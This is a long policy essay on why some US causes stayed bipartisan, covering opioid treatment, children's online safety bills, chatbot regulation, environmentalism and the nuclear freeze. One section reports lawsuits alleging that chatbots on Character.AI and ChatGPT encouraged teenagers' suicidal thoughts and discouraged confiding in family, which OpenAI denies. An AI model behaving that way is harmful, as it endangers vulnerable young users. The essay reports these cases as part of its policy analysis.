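Experiments have tested how readers respond to stories about addiction. Tanika Raychaudhuri and two colleagues found that sympathetic stories made white Americans favour treatment over punishment whether the drug user was Black or white, though the effect was smaller when the user was Black, according to the Niskanen Center's *How race makes us less punitive on opioid policy*. The political scientists Justin de Benedictis-Kessner and Michael Hankinson gave white and Black respondents a profile of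 an addicted person, randomly varying the person's race, sex and home area. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How opioid treatment centers can overcome bipartisan NIMBYism to build local support* (2024), they report that respondents of both races were more willing to fund treatment after reading about someone of their own race, while sharing a sex or type of neighbourhood made no similar difference. White voters greatly outnumber Black voters, so even if both groups favour their own race equally, the overall effect favours white victims.

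There are several replies:

- Many people first took opioids on a doctor's advice, which was not true of crack.
- Crack dealing brought a wave of murders, and voters were frightened of it.
- Doctors had effective medicines for opioid addiction and had none for crack.
- Congress also raised penalties for methamphetamine in the 1990s, when most of its users were white.

These replies show that race was not the only cause, but they don't explain the results of the experiments, which varied only the person's identity.

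Race probably helps to explain why Congress responded to crack with prison in 1986 and to opioids with treatment in 2016, but it does less to explain why both responses were bipartisan. The House first passed the crack penalties by 392 votes to 16, with support from some Black members, including Charles Rangel of New York. Since 2020 Black Americans have died of overdoses at a higher rate than white Americans, yet most members of both parties voted to renew the SUPPORT Act.

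### Voters, money and clinics

How much Democratic and Republican voters agree depends heavily on the question. In a 2023 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, 90 percent of adults supported addiction treatment centres in their community, including at least three-quarters of each party. But in the survey that Good Authority describes, 52 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans wanted Congress to spend more on the problem. The Program for Public Consultation's *Large Bipartisan Majorities Favor Congress Funding Substance Abuse Treatment* reports much wider agreement on federal funding, but the 2,607 voters it surveyed had first seen a detailed presentation of the proposals, which most voters never get.

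In *Concentrated Burdens* (2019), De Benedictis-Kessner and Hankinson tested how far self-interest explains such differences, using a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. They described a $100 million state programme and randomly varied who would pay for it. In one version, households above the state's median income paid $55 and the rest paid $5. In the other, people in areas with many overdoses paid $55 and people elsewhere paid $5. A majority supported charging richer households more, but fewer people supported the version that charged more in areas with many overdoses.

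Kwakwa reports in *How Self-Interest and Partisanship Affect Public Opinion about Opioid Treatment Policy* that Republicans were less supportive overall, and that party had almost twice the effect of self-interest. But when richer households paid, lower-income Republicans moved towards the Democrats, closing more than half of the gap between the parties.

The researchers also asked about a new clinic for methadone, another treatment for opioid addiction. Patients may have to visit daily at first, so distance matters to them. Some respondents read that the clinic would be two miles from their home, and others a quarter of a mile. Support was 15 percentage points lower for the nearer clinic among both Democrats and Republicans, though Democrats were more favourable on average. A politician who supports treatment in Congress may therefore face opposition from voters of either party when a clinic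 is proposed near their homes.

### Fentanyl and the border

Fentanyl gave Republicans a way to connect overdoses with immigration, which already sharply divided the parties. Mexican cartels make most of the fentanyl that Americans use. Trump campaigned on fentanyl in 2024 and cited it in 2025 to justify tariffs on Mexico, Canada and China. Democrats answer that officers find most smuggled fentanyl at legal crossings, and that most people convicted of trafficking it are American citizens. Seizures only show where officers catch smugglers, so they don't measure how much comes across elsewhere.

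Chemists can alter fentanyl slightly to make a new drug that existing bans don't name. In 2018 the government temporarily put all such variants in Schedule I, the most restricted class of drugs, and the HALT Fentanyl Act made this permanent. Selling 100 grams of a mixture containing a variant brings at least ten years in prison. Ordinary fentanyl, which hospitals use, stayed in Schedule II, and selling it illegally already carried long sentences, so the act changed less than the speeches about it suggested.

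Bereaved families were on both sides of the debate over the HALT Fentanyl Act. Addison McDowell, a North Carolina Republican whose younger brother died of an overdose, supported it and called fentanyl a "bioweapon" in an interview with The Daily Signal. In Drug Policy Alliance's *Parents, Police, and Advocates Condemn Senate Passage of HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025), parents joined other opponents in objecting to the act's mandatory sentences and to its restrictions on drugs that nobody had tested for medical use. Supporters replied that researchers could still study those drugs.

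All 16 senators who voted no were Democrats, the Associated Press reported, and House Democrats split almost evenly. But Democratic support in the House had grown from 74 votes for an earlier version in 2023, according to The Hill, to 98 in February 2025 and 104 that June. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Find Rare Agreement in Cracking Down on Fentanyl* links the Senate result to Democrats' worry, after losing the 2024 election, that they had to attract voters beyond their base. Some Democrats may therefore have voted yes more because of that worry than because they agreed on drug policy.

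Congress put criminal penalties and treatment in separate bills, so Democrats who disliked the HALT Act's prison sentences could still vote for treatment. The House passed the two bills eight days apart.

Treatment also has a disputed part, harm reduction, which means services that make drug use less dangerous for people who haven't stopped. Both parties' voters accept free naloxone. But KFF found that 61 percent of Democrats and only a quarter of Republicans supported supervised places to take drugs. In 2026 the Trump administration was cutting support for clean syringes and for hotlines that people can call while they use drugs. Douglas told reporters that such services were the reason deaths were falling. Jennings reports that federal health officials list naloxone, treatment and changes in the drug supply as possible causes. They have not measured how much each contributed, so supporters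 of syringe programmes and supporters of tighter borders can each credit their own policy for the decline.

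## Why has children's online safety drawn both parties?

As with opioids, bereaved parents campaigning for children's online safety blame large companies, and the two causes sometimes overlap. Deb Schmill's 18-year-old daughter Becca died in 2020 from fentanyl-laced drugs bought from a dealer she found through social media. Schmill and other parents have since lobbied Congress for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would make online platforms legally responsible for reducing certain harms to minors. Its main sponsors are Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The Senate passed it in 2024 with three votes against, but in November 2026 it still wasn't law.

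### The Facebook documents and the parents' campaign

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles about internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied at Facebook (now Meta), which owns Instagram. One company slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure described only girls who already had such problems, and that on most other problems in the survey, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Teenagers' beliefs about what causes their problems are weak evidence of the real cause. But Facebook had found a worrying result in its own research and told the public little about it, which angered both parties.

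That October, Haugen testified before a subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired and on which Blackburn was the senior Republican. The two senators introduced KOSA four months later. Parents then became the bill's most visible lobbyists, carrying photographs of their children to hearings. At a January 2024 hearing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stood up and apologised to the families behind him after the Republican senator Josh Hawley pressed him.

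The Senate passed KOSA that July by 91 votes to 3 (Connecticut Public, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal’s Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee and Democrat Ron Wyden voted against it. As with drunk driving, each party could support the cause for its own reasons. Democrats tended to talk about mental health and corporate responsibility, and Republicans about parents' authority and sexual material. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) presents such laws as a way for Republicans to defend their claim to be the pro-family party.

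The House never voted on the Senate's bill. House Republican leaders said their members had concerns, mostly about free speech. The sponsors revised the text with X, Elon Musk's platform, but Speaker Mike Johnson still withheld his support in December 2024. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and the sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025.

### What the duty of care would require

The disputed part of KOSA is its "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent or reduce listed harms to minors. According to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*, these harms include sexual exploitation, suicidal behaviour, eating disorders, substance use disorders and compulsive use. Some diagnosable forms of anxiety and depression also count if linked to compulsive use. Separate provisions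 would give minors the most protective settings by default and let them or their parents switch off features such as autoplay.

Suppose a 14-year-old watches a few videos about dieting. The recommendation system picks whatever is likely to keep her watching, and within a week it is showing her videos of people who boast of eating almost nothing. Under the duty of care, the platform would have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to stop its system from recommending those videos to her, but it wouldn't have to delete them. Because the duty sets a standard rather than a list of required steps, it can cover features that don't exist yet. For the same reason, a company can't be sure in advance that it has done enough.

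### Why the Take It Down Act passed first

The Take It Down Act of 2025 deals with a much narrower harm, the publication of intimate images without consent, including fakes made with AI. Elliston Berry of Texas was 14 when a classmate made fake nude pictures of her and spread them on Snapchat. Some stayed up for months, until the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, contacted the company. Cruz sponsored the bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Melania Trump campaigned for it, which gave Republicans an unusually clear signal to support it, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

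| | Take It Down Act | Kids Online Safety Act (Senate version) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Intimate images published without consent | A list running from sexual exploitation to some forms of depression |
| What a platform must do | Remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | Take reasonable care in designing its features |
| Industry | Meta, Google and TikTok in favour | Microsoft and Snap in favour; a trade group that includes Meta and Google against |
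| Votes | Senate: no recorded vote; House: 409–2 | Senate: 91–3 in 2024; House: no vote on this version |

Take It Down had critics too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned that people would use false requests to get lawful posts removed, and President Trump told Congress that he planned to use the law for himself. But hardly anyone defends the images it targets, and most states already punished people who published real ones. Platforms could comply by handling complaints, whereas KOSA might make them change the features that keep people looking at advertisements, which is how they earn most of their money. Congress quickly passed Take It Down, which costs platforms less, and has held up KOSA for years, as Schwartz and Paul's theory of consensus movements would predict.

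### Objections from left and right

Early opponents on the left feared that KOSA would be used against LGBTQ material. The first versions let state attorneys general enforce the duty of care, so a conservative attorney general could have claimed that posts about being transgender made children anxious or depressed. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had given opponents reason to worry in 2023, when it said that keeping "trans content" from children was protecting them. In February 2024 the sponsors tied the duty more closely to design features and left its enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alone. GLAAD and several other LGBTQ groups then dropped their opposition. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, voted for the bill in committee in 2026 but still thinks officials could use it against LGBTQ young people, a risk that now depends on who runs the FTC.

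The free-speech objection comes from both the left and the right. The American Civil Liberties Union and Paul both oppose the bill. Paul argues that platforms would restrict lawful material to avoid liability, and Ibrahim (2026) agrees in *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt*. Conservative Ladies of America, in *The Federal Internet Control Deal Disguised as “Protecting Kids”*, objects that regulators would replace parents' judgment with their own.

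The sponsors answer that the bill regulates design and does not stop minors from searching for anything. They also added a ban on enforcement based on users' viewpoints. Their answer is good for infinite scroll and autoplay but weaker for recommendations, because changing recommendations changes which speech a child sees. In 2024 the Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to display can be protected expression, but it left open whether this covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. A regulator can also affect speech without winning a case, since a cautious company may hide a whole subject from teenagers to avoid being sued.

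Age checks raise a privacy problem. KOSA does not require them, but a platform with special duties to minors has to know who the minors are. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) quotes an online post by Joe Mullin of EFF, who wrote that services would probably turn to driving licences, passports and face scans under a similar House bill. A platform could avoid checking ages by giving adults the same protections, though it might lose money. The sponsors have responded with a study of whether phones or operating systems could pass on a user's age range without every website collecting documents. Mandatory checks divide the parties more than KOSA does. In August 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee advanced KOSA by voice vote and, on the same day, split 15 to 13 on party lines over a bill requiring pornography sites to verify ages, according to its *Commerce Committee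 Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

### Two versions in 2026

The fourth objection, that a federal law might override stronger state ones, shaped the House's alternative, the KIDS Act. The bill replaces the duty of care with "reasonable policies" on a shorter list of harms. Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules* lists these harms as severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale or use of drugs, alcohol and gambling, and financial deception. Eating disorders, depression and suicide are not on the list.

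A House committee approved the first draft in March with only Republican votes. That month, The Tech Oversight Project (2026), parents' groups and a teachers' union complained in a letter that the draft contained every loophole the companies had sought. In June the committee's leaders, the Republican Brett Guthrie and the Democrat Frank Pallone, agreed on a new draft that allowed stricter state laws and added privacy protections for minors. The House passed it on June 29 by 267 to 117. Republicans voted 162 to 32 in favor and Democrats 104 to 85, though the published party counts omit one yes vote. The House used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so the bill passed with only 11 votes to spare.

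The deal did not satisfy KOSA's sponsors. Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, argued that if a federal law expressly disclaimed any duty of care, companies could tell courts that state law imposed none either (Casper, 2026, *Democratic Senators Oppose ‘Weak’ House Kids Online Safety Act*). Pallone replied that the bill set a minimum and that states could still adopt their own duty of care. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, published a statement in which some members of ParentsSOS, a group of bereaved families, thanked Guthrie and Pallone for "meaningful improvements." In July ParentsSOS (2026) asked the Senate committee to approve KOSA without amendments.

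By August the Senate bill had 75 co-sponsors. On September 30 Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Paul objected. One senator can block that shortcut but can't defeat a bill with this much support in an ordinary vote. But an ordinary vote can take days of the Senate's time, and its leaders had not scheduled one. Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* reports that in November 45 state and territorial attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to pass the Senate version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month. If the two chambers do not agree before the new Congress meets in January 2027, KOSA's supporters will have to start again.

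### Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media have harmed teenagers' mental health. Depression, anxiety and self-harm among American teenagers rose sharply from about 2012, just as most of them were getting smartphones. The rise was steep among girls, who use social media more than boys do, and some other countries saw similar increases.

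Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in a review for *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects but found small effects, mixed results or no effect. Where heavy use and depression occur together, she thinks the reason may be that depressed teenagers turn to social media more. In a much-cited 2019 analysis of surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being.

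Haidt objects that this figure mixes boys with girls, and television with Instagram. Among girls, he puts the correlation between social media use and poor mental health at about 0.15 to 0.20. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so even by his figures, social media use accounts for only about 2 to 4 percent of the variation in girls' mental health. If social media is the cause, that could still mean a lot of unhappy girls in a country of this size.

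Experiments have not settled the matter. Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined 27 of them and found an average effect too small to distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch answered that he had included very short experiments, in which people may still be missing their phones, and that longer ones showed a benefit from cutting down. Experiments on individuals also can't test one of Haidt's main claims, that social media harms whole groups of friends, because a girl who quits alone may just lose touch with everyone who stayed.

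A study by Luca Braghieri and two colleagues (2022) avoids that difficulty. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so the researchers could compare colleges that already had it with colleges that did not. Students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived. This is fairly good evidence of a causal effect, but it covers only college students and a much simpler website than today's. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

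The case that social media harms some teenagers is stronger than the case that it explains most of the rise in depression. Politicians have not split by party over how much harm it does. Joe Biden's surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, asked for warning labels on social media in 2024, and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, sent Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* to other governors. Part of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) doesn't depend on that question, because it addresses sexual exploitation, which nobody doubts harms children.

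### What the courts have done

In October 2023, 41 states and the District of Columbia sued Meta, most of them in a single federal case. Thousands of families and school districts also sued Meta and other platforms. Section 230's protection for websites was the main obstacle, so the plaintiffs' lawyers mostly challenged how the companies had designed and promoted their products.

Two juries accepted versions of this argument in March 2026. In New Mexico, where state investigators had posed as children online, jurors found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who had used their services since childhood, and awarded her a total of $6 million. Meta had argued that her difficulties had other causes. The Los Angeles jurors had to decide only whether the design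 had contributed substantially to one person's harm, so their verdict is not a finding about teenagers in general.

In August Meta agreed to pay a group of states up to about $17 billion, restrict minors' use of its platforms and get better at detecting users under 18. A court still has to approve the settlement. Within this cause, it is the best evidence against Schwartz and Paul's argument, because it would impose a large cost on a company that fought hard. As with opioids, the settlement came from lawsuits, not from Congress.

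### From social media to chatbots

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in Florida in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot playing an invented character on Character.AI. Garcia sued the company and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Matthew and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot repeatedly directed him to seek help.

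Garcia and Matthew Raine told their stories to a Senate subcommittee on September 16, 2025. Hawley, its chairman, introduced the GUARD Act with Blumenthal the next month. It would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbot companies verify users' ages, and make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct or encourage suicide. Critics again object on privacy grounds, since adults would have to prove their age to use an ordinary chatbot. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that families wrote to the leaders of two Senate committees in April to ask for strict rules.

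Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, proposed the milder CHATBOT Act, which relies on parental supervision rather than a ban. Children would use chatbots through family accounts, teenagers would need a parent's consent, and companies would have to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from assisting suicide. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it without opposition in August 2026. The committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists backers ranging from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, to the American Federation of Teachers. They also include Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaign for broader AI regulation.

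States acted sooner. New York requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are not human. California's 2025 law adds protections for minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, and lets injured users sue. Republican-led Utah regulated mental health chatbots the same year. Parents' views on such rules hardly differ by party. In a poll described in the National Parents Union's *Parents Demand Real AI Guardrails* (2026), 85 percent of Republican-leaning parents and 86 percent of Democratic-leaning parents wanted chatbots to alert parents when a child asks about harmful or illegal activity. The organisation campaigns for these rules, so the small gap between the parties is more informative than the high overall support.

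### The offer to trade child safety for preemption

The popularity of child safety made it useful to people who wanted other policies passed. The White House and much of the technology industry wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, but the Senate rejected one attempt 99 to 1 in 2025. In March 2026 Blackburn, who had helped defeat that attempt, circulated a draft that combined preemption with protections for children and artists (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). By June she was negotiating a package with the White House.

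The package would give the child-safety side the Senate version of KOSA and a law on age checks in app stores. It would also include the NO FAKES Act, which targets unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and faces. In return, it would override state AI laws on the subjects it covered, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*. So it might override a state law on voice copies but leave in place one on an unrelated use of AI.

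Democrats who supported KOSA refused to accept preemption of state laws in exchange for it. Blumenthal, KOSA's co-author, said that preemption "should not be a part of it, period". Republicans and conservatives disagreed with one another. Blackburn wanted the deal, but the Institute for Family Studies, in *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy*, warned Trump that weakening state laws before Congress had passed strong federal ones would leave children unprotected. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted preemption but didn't think it was worth accepting KOSA to get it, because of the bill's effect on speech.

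Parents' groups were wary of the trade because they had fought for many of the state laws it would override. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports that child-safety organisations were uncomfortable with overriding state laws and that the White House was divided over how far to go. In February, ParentsSOS and several foundations named after dead children had already signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's letter against preemption (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic AI risk, also signed it.

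The package was not ready for the Commerce Committee's August meeting, so the committee voted on the children's bills without it. A broader Senate draft in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while still overriding state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By the end of that month, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. The leading House AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, would take a different approach to children by preempting some state rules for AI developers but leaving state protections for minors in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

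## Why did environmental protection and the nuclear freeze become party causes?

The causes described so far mostly kept support in both parties, so they can't show on their own which of their features mattered. Church support for all of them, for example, would prove little if churches had also backed causes that became partisan. Environmental protection and the early-1980s campaign to freeze nuclear weapons are useful comparisons because both began with large majorities and sponsors from both parties, and both ended up as Democratic causes. Any feature they had is not enough to keep a cause bipartisan. A feature found in the successful causes but missing from these two may have mattered, though two cases that differ in so many other ways can't prove it.

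### The environment after 1970

Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed the Clean Air Act of 1970 after the House passed it with one vote against and the Senate with none. Twenty years later another Republican, George H. W. Bush, signed amendments that made power stations cut the emissions that cause acid rain. The Senate had approved the amendments by 89 votes to 10.

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress on their votes. In the early 1970s the average Democrat scored roughly 20 points higher than the average Republican, and by 2017 the difference was more than 80 points.

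Voters also divided by party, but later. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* uses the General Social Survey, which has included a question about environmental spending since the 1970s. At first Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say the government spent too little. The gap closed by the end of the 1980s, and in 1990 more than 70 percent of each party wanted more spending. Over the next 20 years Republican support fell steeply while Democratic support barely changed. On similar questions, Gallup found a gap of 15 points in 1997 and more than 50 in 2021.

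### Was the split avoidable?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published Jeffrey Heninger's report "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?" in 2024. Heninger argues that particular leaders caused the partisan split through their choices and alliances, and could have avoided it. According to the summary in *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, climate scientists and environmentalists sought out Democratic politicians in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. The most important of these Democrats was Al Gore, who became vice president in 1993.

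In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger blames two defeats in particular for making environmental protection a party cause. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the BTU tax, which taxed the energy content of fuels rather than greenhouse gases and exempted favoured industries. Congress dropped it, and Republicans campaigned against it in 1994, when they won the House. In 1997 the administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which limited rich countries' emissions, although the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty that spared developing countries. Heninger thinks these failures gave fossil-fuel companies an opportunity to ally with Republicans. He also blames the shift from local disputes, such as smog in Los Angeles, to a global one, because local disputes often produce alliances across party lines.

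Heninger has fairly good evidence against the rival explanation that the parties were dividing over everything. A 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies found no significant left-right gap on climate in seven of them, and the American gap was almost twice as large as any other. France and South Korea have bitter party conflict but almost no gap on climate. AI Impacts found no correlation between general polarisation and polarisation over climate in the 14 countries with data on both. That is a small sample, however, and general polarisation may still explain why the American split kept widening after it began. In two 2011 polls in swing states, Republicans and Democrats who knew little about climate change held similar views, while those who knew more were further apart, which fits Zaller's model of elite cues.

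*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, a mock peer review that recommends rejecting the report, offers a second rival explanation. On this account, environmentalists and fossil-fuel companies had irreconcilable interests, and each side was strong enough to win serious political representation. They clashed in the 1990s because governments then first proposed policies that would seriously cut the companies' profits. The reviewer found very little support in the report for the claim that Republicans and conservative think tanks were open to an alliance, and objects that it never says what the movement should have done instead. But Heninger reports that in 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism. In a discussion of *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, he concedes that comparing countries and periods is not the same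 as knowing what would have happened, but he thinks it helps.

High costs explain why climate policy met opposition better than they explain why the opponents gathered in one party. In the early 1990s many coal and oil states still elected Democrats. One of them, David Boren of Oklahoma, helped kill the BTU tax in the Senate, and another, Robert Byrd of West Virginia, co-wrote the resolution that passed 95 to 0. The 1990 amendments also burdened coal-burning power companies, but those companies could install equipment to clean their smoke and keep burning coal, whereas a serious climate policy would eventually mean selling much less coal. Some conflict over climate was therefore probably unavoidable. It is less certain that the conflict had to follow party lines. Heninger has shown that it did not do so everywhere, but not that American environmentalists could have prevented it.

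Ronald Reagan's hostility to environmental rules was not enough to make environmental protection a party cause. His first appointees to run the Interior Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, James Watt and Anne Gorsuch, tried to loosen those rules, and both had resigned by the end of 1983. Support for environmental spending rose during the 1980s, and it rose more among Republicans than among Democrats.

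### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote its founding document in 1980. Peace groups had earlier wanted the United States to stop on its own, and she told them that most Americans would support a halt by both countries.

The freeze organisers tried to look mainstream, turning down offices on the East Coast and putting their headquarters in St. Louis. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that when parts of western Massachusetts voted on the freeze in November 1980, it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried the same day. Reagan then began a large military build-up, and members of his administration talked of fighting a limited nuclear war, which frightened many people into joining the movement.

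On June 12, 1982, a huge crowd rallied in New York for the freeze. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* puts it at nearly a million, and a textbook from Macmillan at 750,000. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. It lost only in Arizona, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze*, and the early count in California was close. About 18 million people voted on it, 60 percent in favour, according to the campaign group Nukewatch. Nearly every large religious body endorsed the freeze except the fundamentalist denominations.

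Polls in 1982 and 1983 found about 72 percent of Americans in favour of a nuclear freeze and 20 percent against. But Maar also cites a *Newsweek* poll from March 1982 in which 43 percent had not heard of the freeze campaign, which means many of its supporters can't have thought about it for long.

### Reagan's opposition

The freeze had sponsors from both parties when it reached Congress in March 1982. Edward Kennedy, the Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the Senate with Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican who had proposed a version in 1979. The rival resolution, from Henry Jackson, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, was also bipartisan. It proposed freezing weapons only at equal and much lower levels, which left room for Reagan's build-up in the meantime (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

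Reagan argued that an immediate freeze would preserve a Soviet lead and leave the Soviets no reason to negotiate reductions. The Soviet Union did lead in land-based missiles, but the United States led at sea and in the air. In November 1982 Reagan also said foreign agents had helped start the freeze movement, a claim that an FBI report did not support.

White House records show how Reagan's staff tried to break up the freeze coalition. They worried most about religious voters, according to *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace* (Peterson, 2011). Catholic bishops were condemning the arms race, and Republicans had lost ground with Catholics in the 1982 midterms. One memo proposed using abortion to divide the bishops. This was a deliberate tactic, whereas abortion had entered the politics of trafficking through disputes over grant rules and medical care. The staff also hoped to turn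 evangelicals against the freeze. One aide assumed that virtually all evangelicals agreed with Reagan, but polls showed that they favoured the freeze by about three to one.

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against missiles. Santese, in *The SDI*, notes that the announcement surprised some of Reagan's own staff. The plan gave people who feared nuclear war something to support other than the freeze.

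### The vote in the House

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the freeze in June 1982 by 26 votes to 9, with seven Republicans in favour, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. The full House then rejected an immediate freeze by two votes. After the midterms, the committee approved a new text by 27 to 9, but only four Republicans voted for it, according to Time's *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended*. During the floor debate, all 214 votes for a motion to limit amendments came from Democrats. Speaker Tip O'Neill insisted that the freeze was not a Democratic issue.

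On May 4, 1983, the House passed the freeze resolution by 278 to 149. About 60 Republicans voted for it, partly because it no longer demanded much. According to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, the United States could keep modernising and deploying weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. Even then, each country could replace old weapons one for one. A late amendment would end the freeze if arms reductions didn't follow within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Supporters and opponents both claimed victory, according to Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't*. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan called the final version "greatly improved" but still refused to support it. Three weeks later the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile.

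The Senate set aside Kennedy's version 58 to 40 that October (Voteview, *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*). The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan won 59 percent of the vote. If opinion had stayed where it was in 1983, at least about half of his voters must have favoured the freeze. Either it was a low priority for them or they trusted Reagan more on the Soviet Union. Press coverage declined, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace group.

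Reagan's opposition to the freeze seems to have divided politicians by party much more than it divided voters. Public support hardly changed in polls between 1982 and 1983, even though Reagan, whom many supporters had voted for, spent the year attacking the freeze. But Republican politicians who backed it now had to defy him, and Democrats had an issue on which most of the public disagreed with him. Once Democrats made the freeze part of their presidential campaign, Republicans who cared about it could not vote for it without voting against their own party.

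### What did the freeze achieve?

Historians disagree about how much the freeze movement influenced policy. The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze, but Wittner credits the movement with pushing Reagan towards arms control. In April 1982, a month after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner adds that Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, took ideas from Western peace campaigners.

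Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit, because it had lost its force before Reagan's re-election and the agreements came afterwards. Reagan had also favoured abolishing atomic weapons as early as 1945, so he may not have needed persuading. Maar thinks the movement was effective. He argues that politicians used its popularity while weakening its resolution, and that the missile shield took away its momentum.

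Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, made an earlier claim that doesn't depend on Reagan's motives. They credited the movement with prompting Congress to hold up money for the MX missile in December 1982, which they called the first time a modern president had lost a vote over an important weapons programme. That success lasted only until the House released the money the following May.

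The movement probably changed what Reagan said and made him more eager to be seen negotiating. It is much less likely that it would have produced a treaty without Gorbachev. Reagan signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the Senate approved it 93 to 5. Most Republican senators were willing to support arms control when their own president proposed it.

### Comparison with the causes that stayed bipartisan

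The table lists features that several of the successful causes had, and whether these two had them.

| Feature | Environment | Nuclear freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Large early majorities in polls | Yes | Yes |
| Sponsors from both parties | Yes in 1970 and 1990, few for the climate plans of the 1990s | Yes |
| Allies outside one party's usual supporters | Yes, especially in local disputes | Yes, including most large churches |
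| Victims people could name | Sometimes for local pollution, rarely for climate | No, since the war had not happened |
| Terms that the main opponent could accept | Yes in 1990, no on climate | No |
| Lasting support from the leaders of both parties | No, after the early 1990s | No |
| A way to win through states or courts | In part | No, it needed Soviet agreement |

Favorable early polls, sponsors from both parties and church support are not enough to keep a movement bipartisan, since the nuclear freeze had all three and still became a Democratic cause within about two years.

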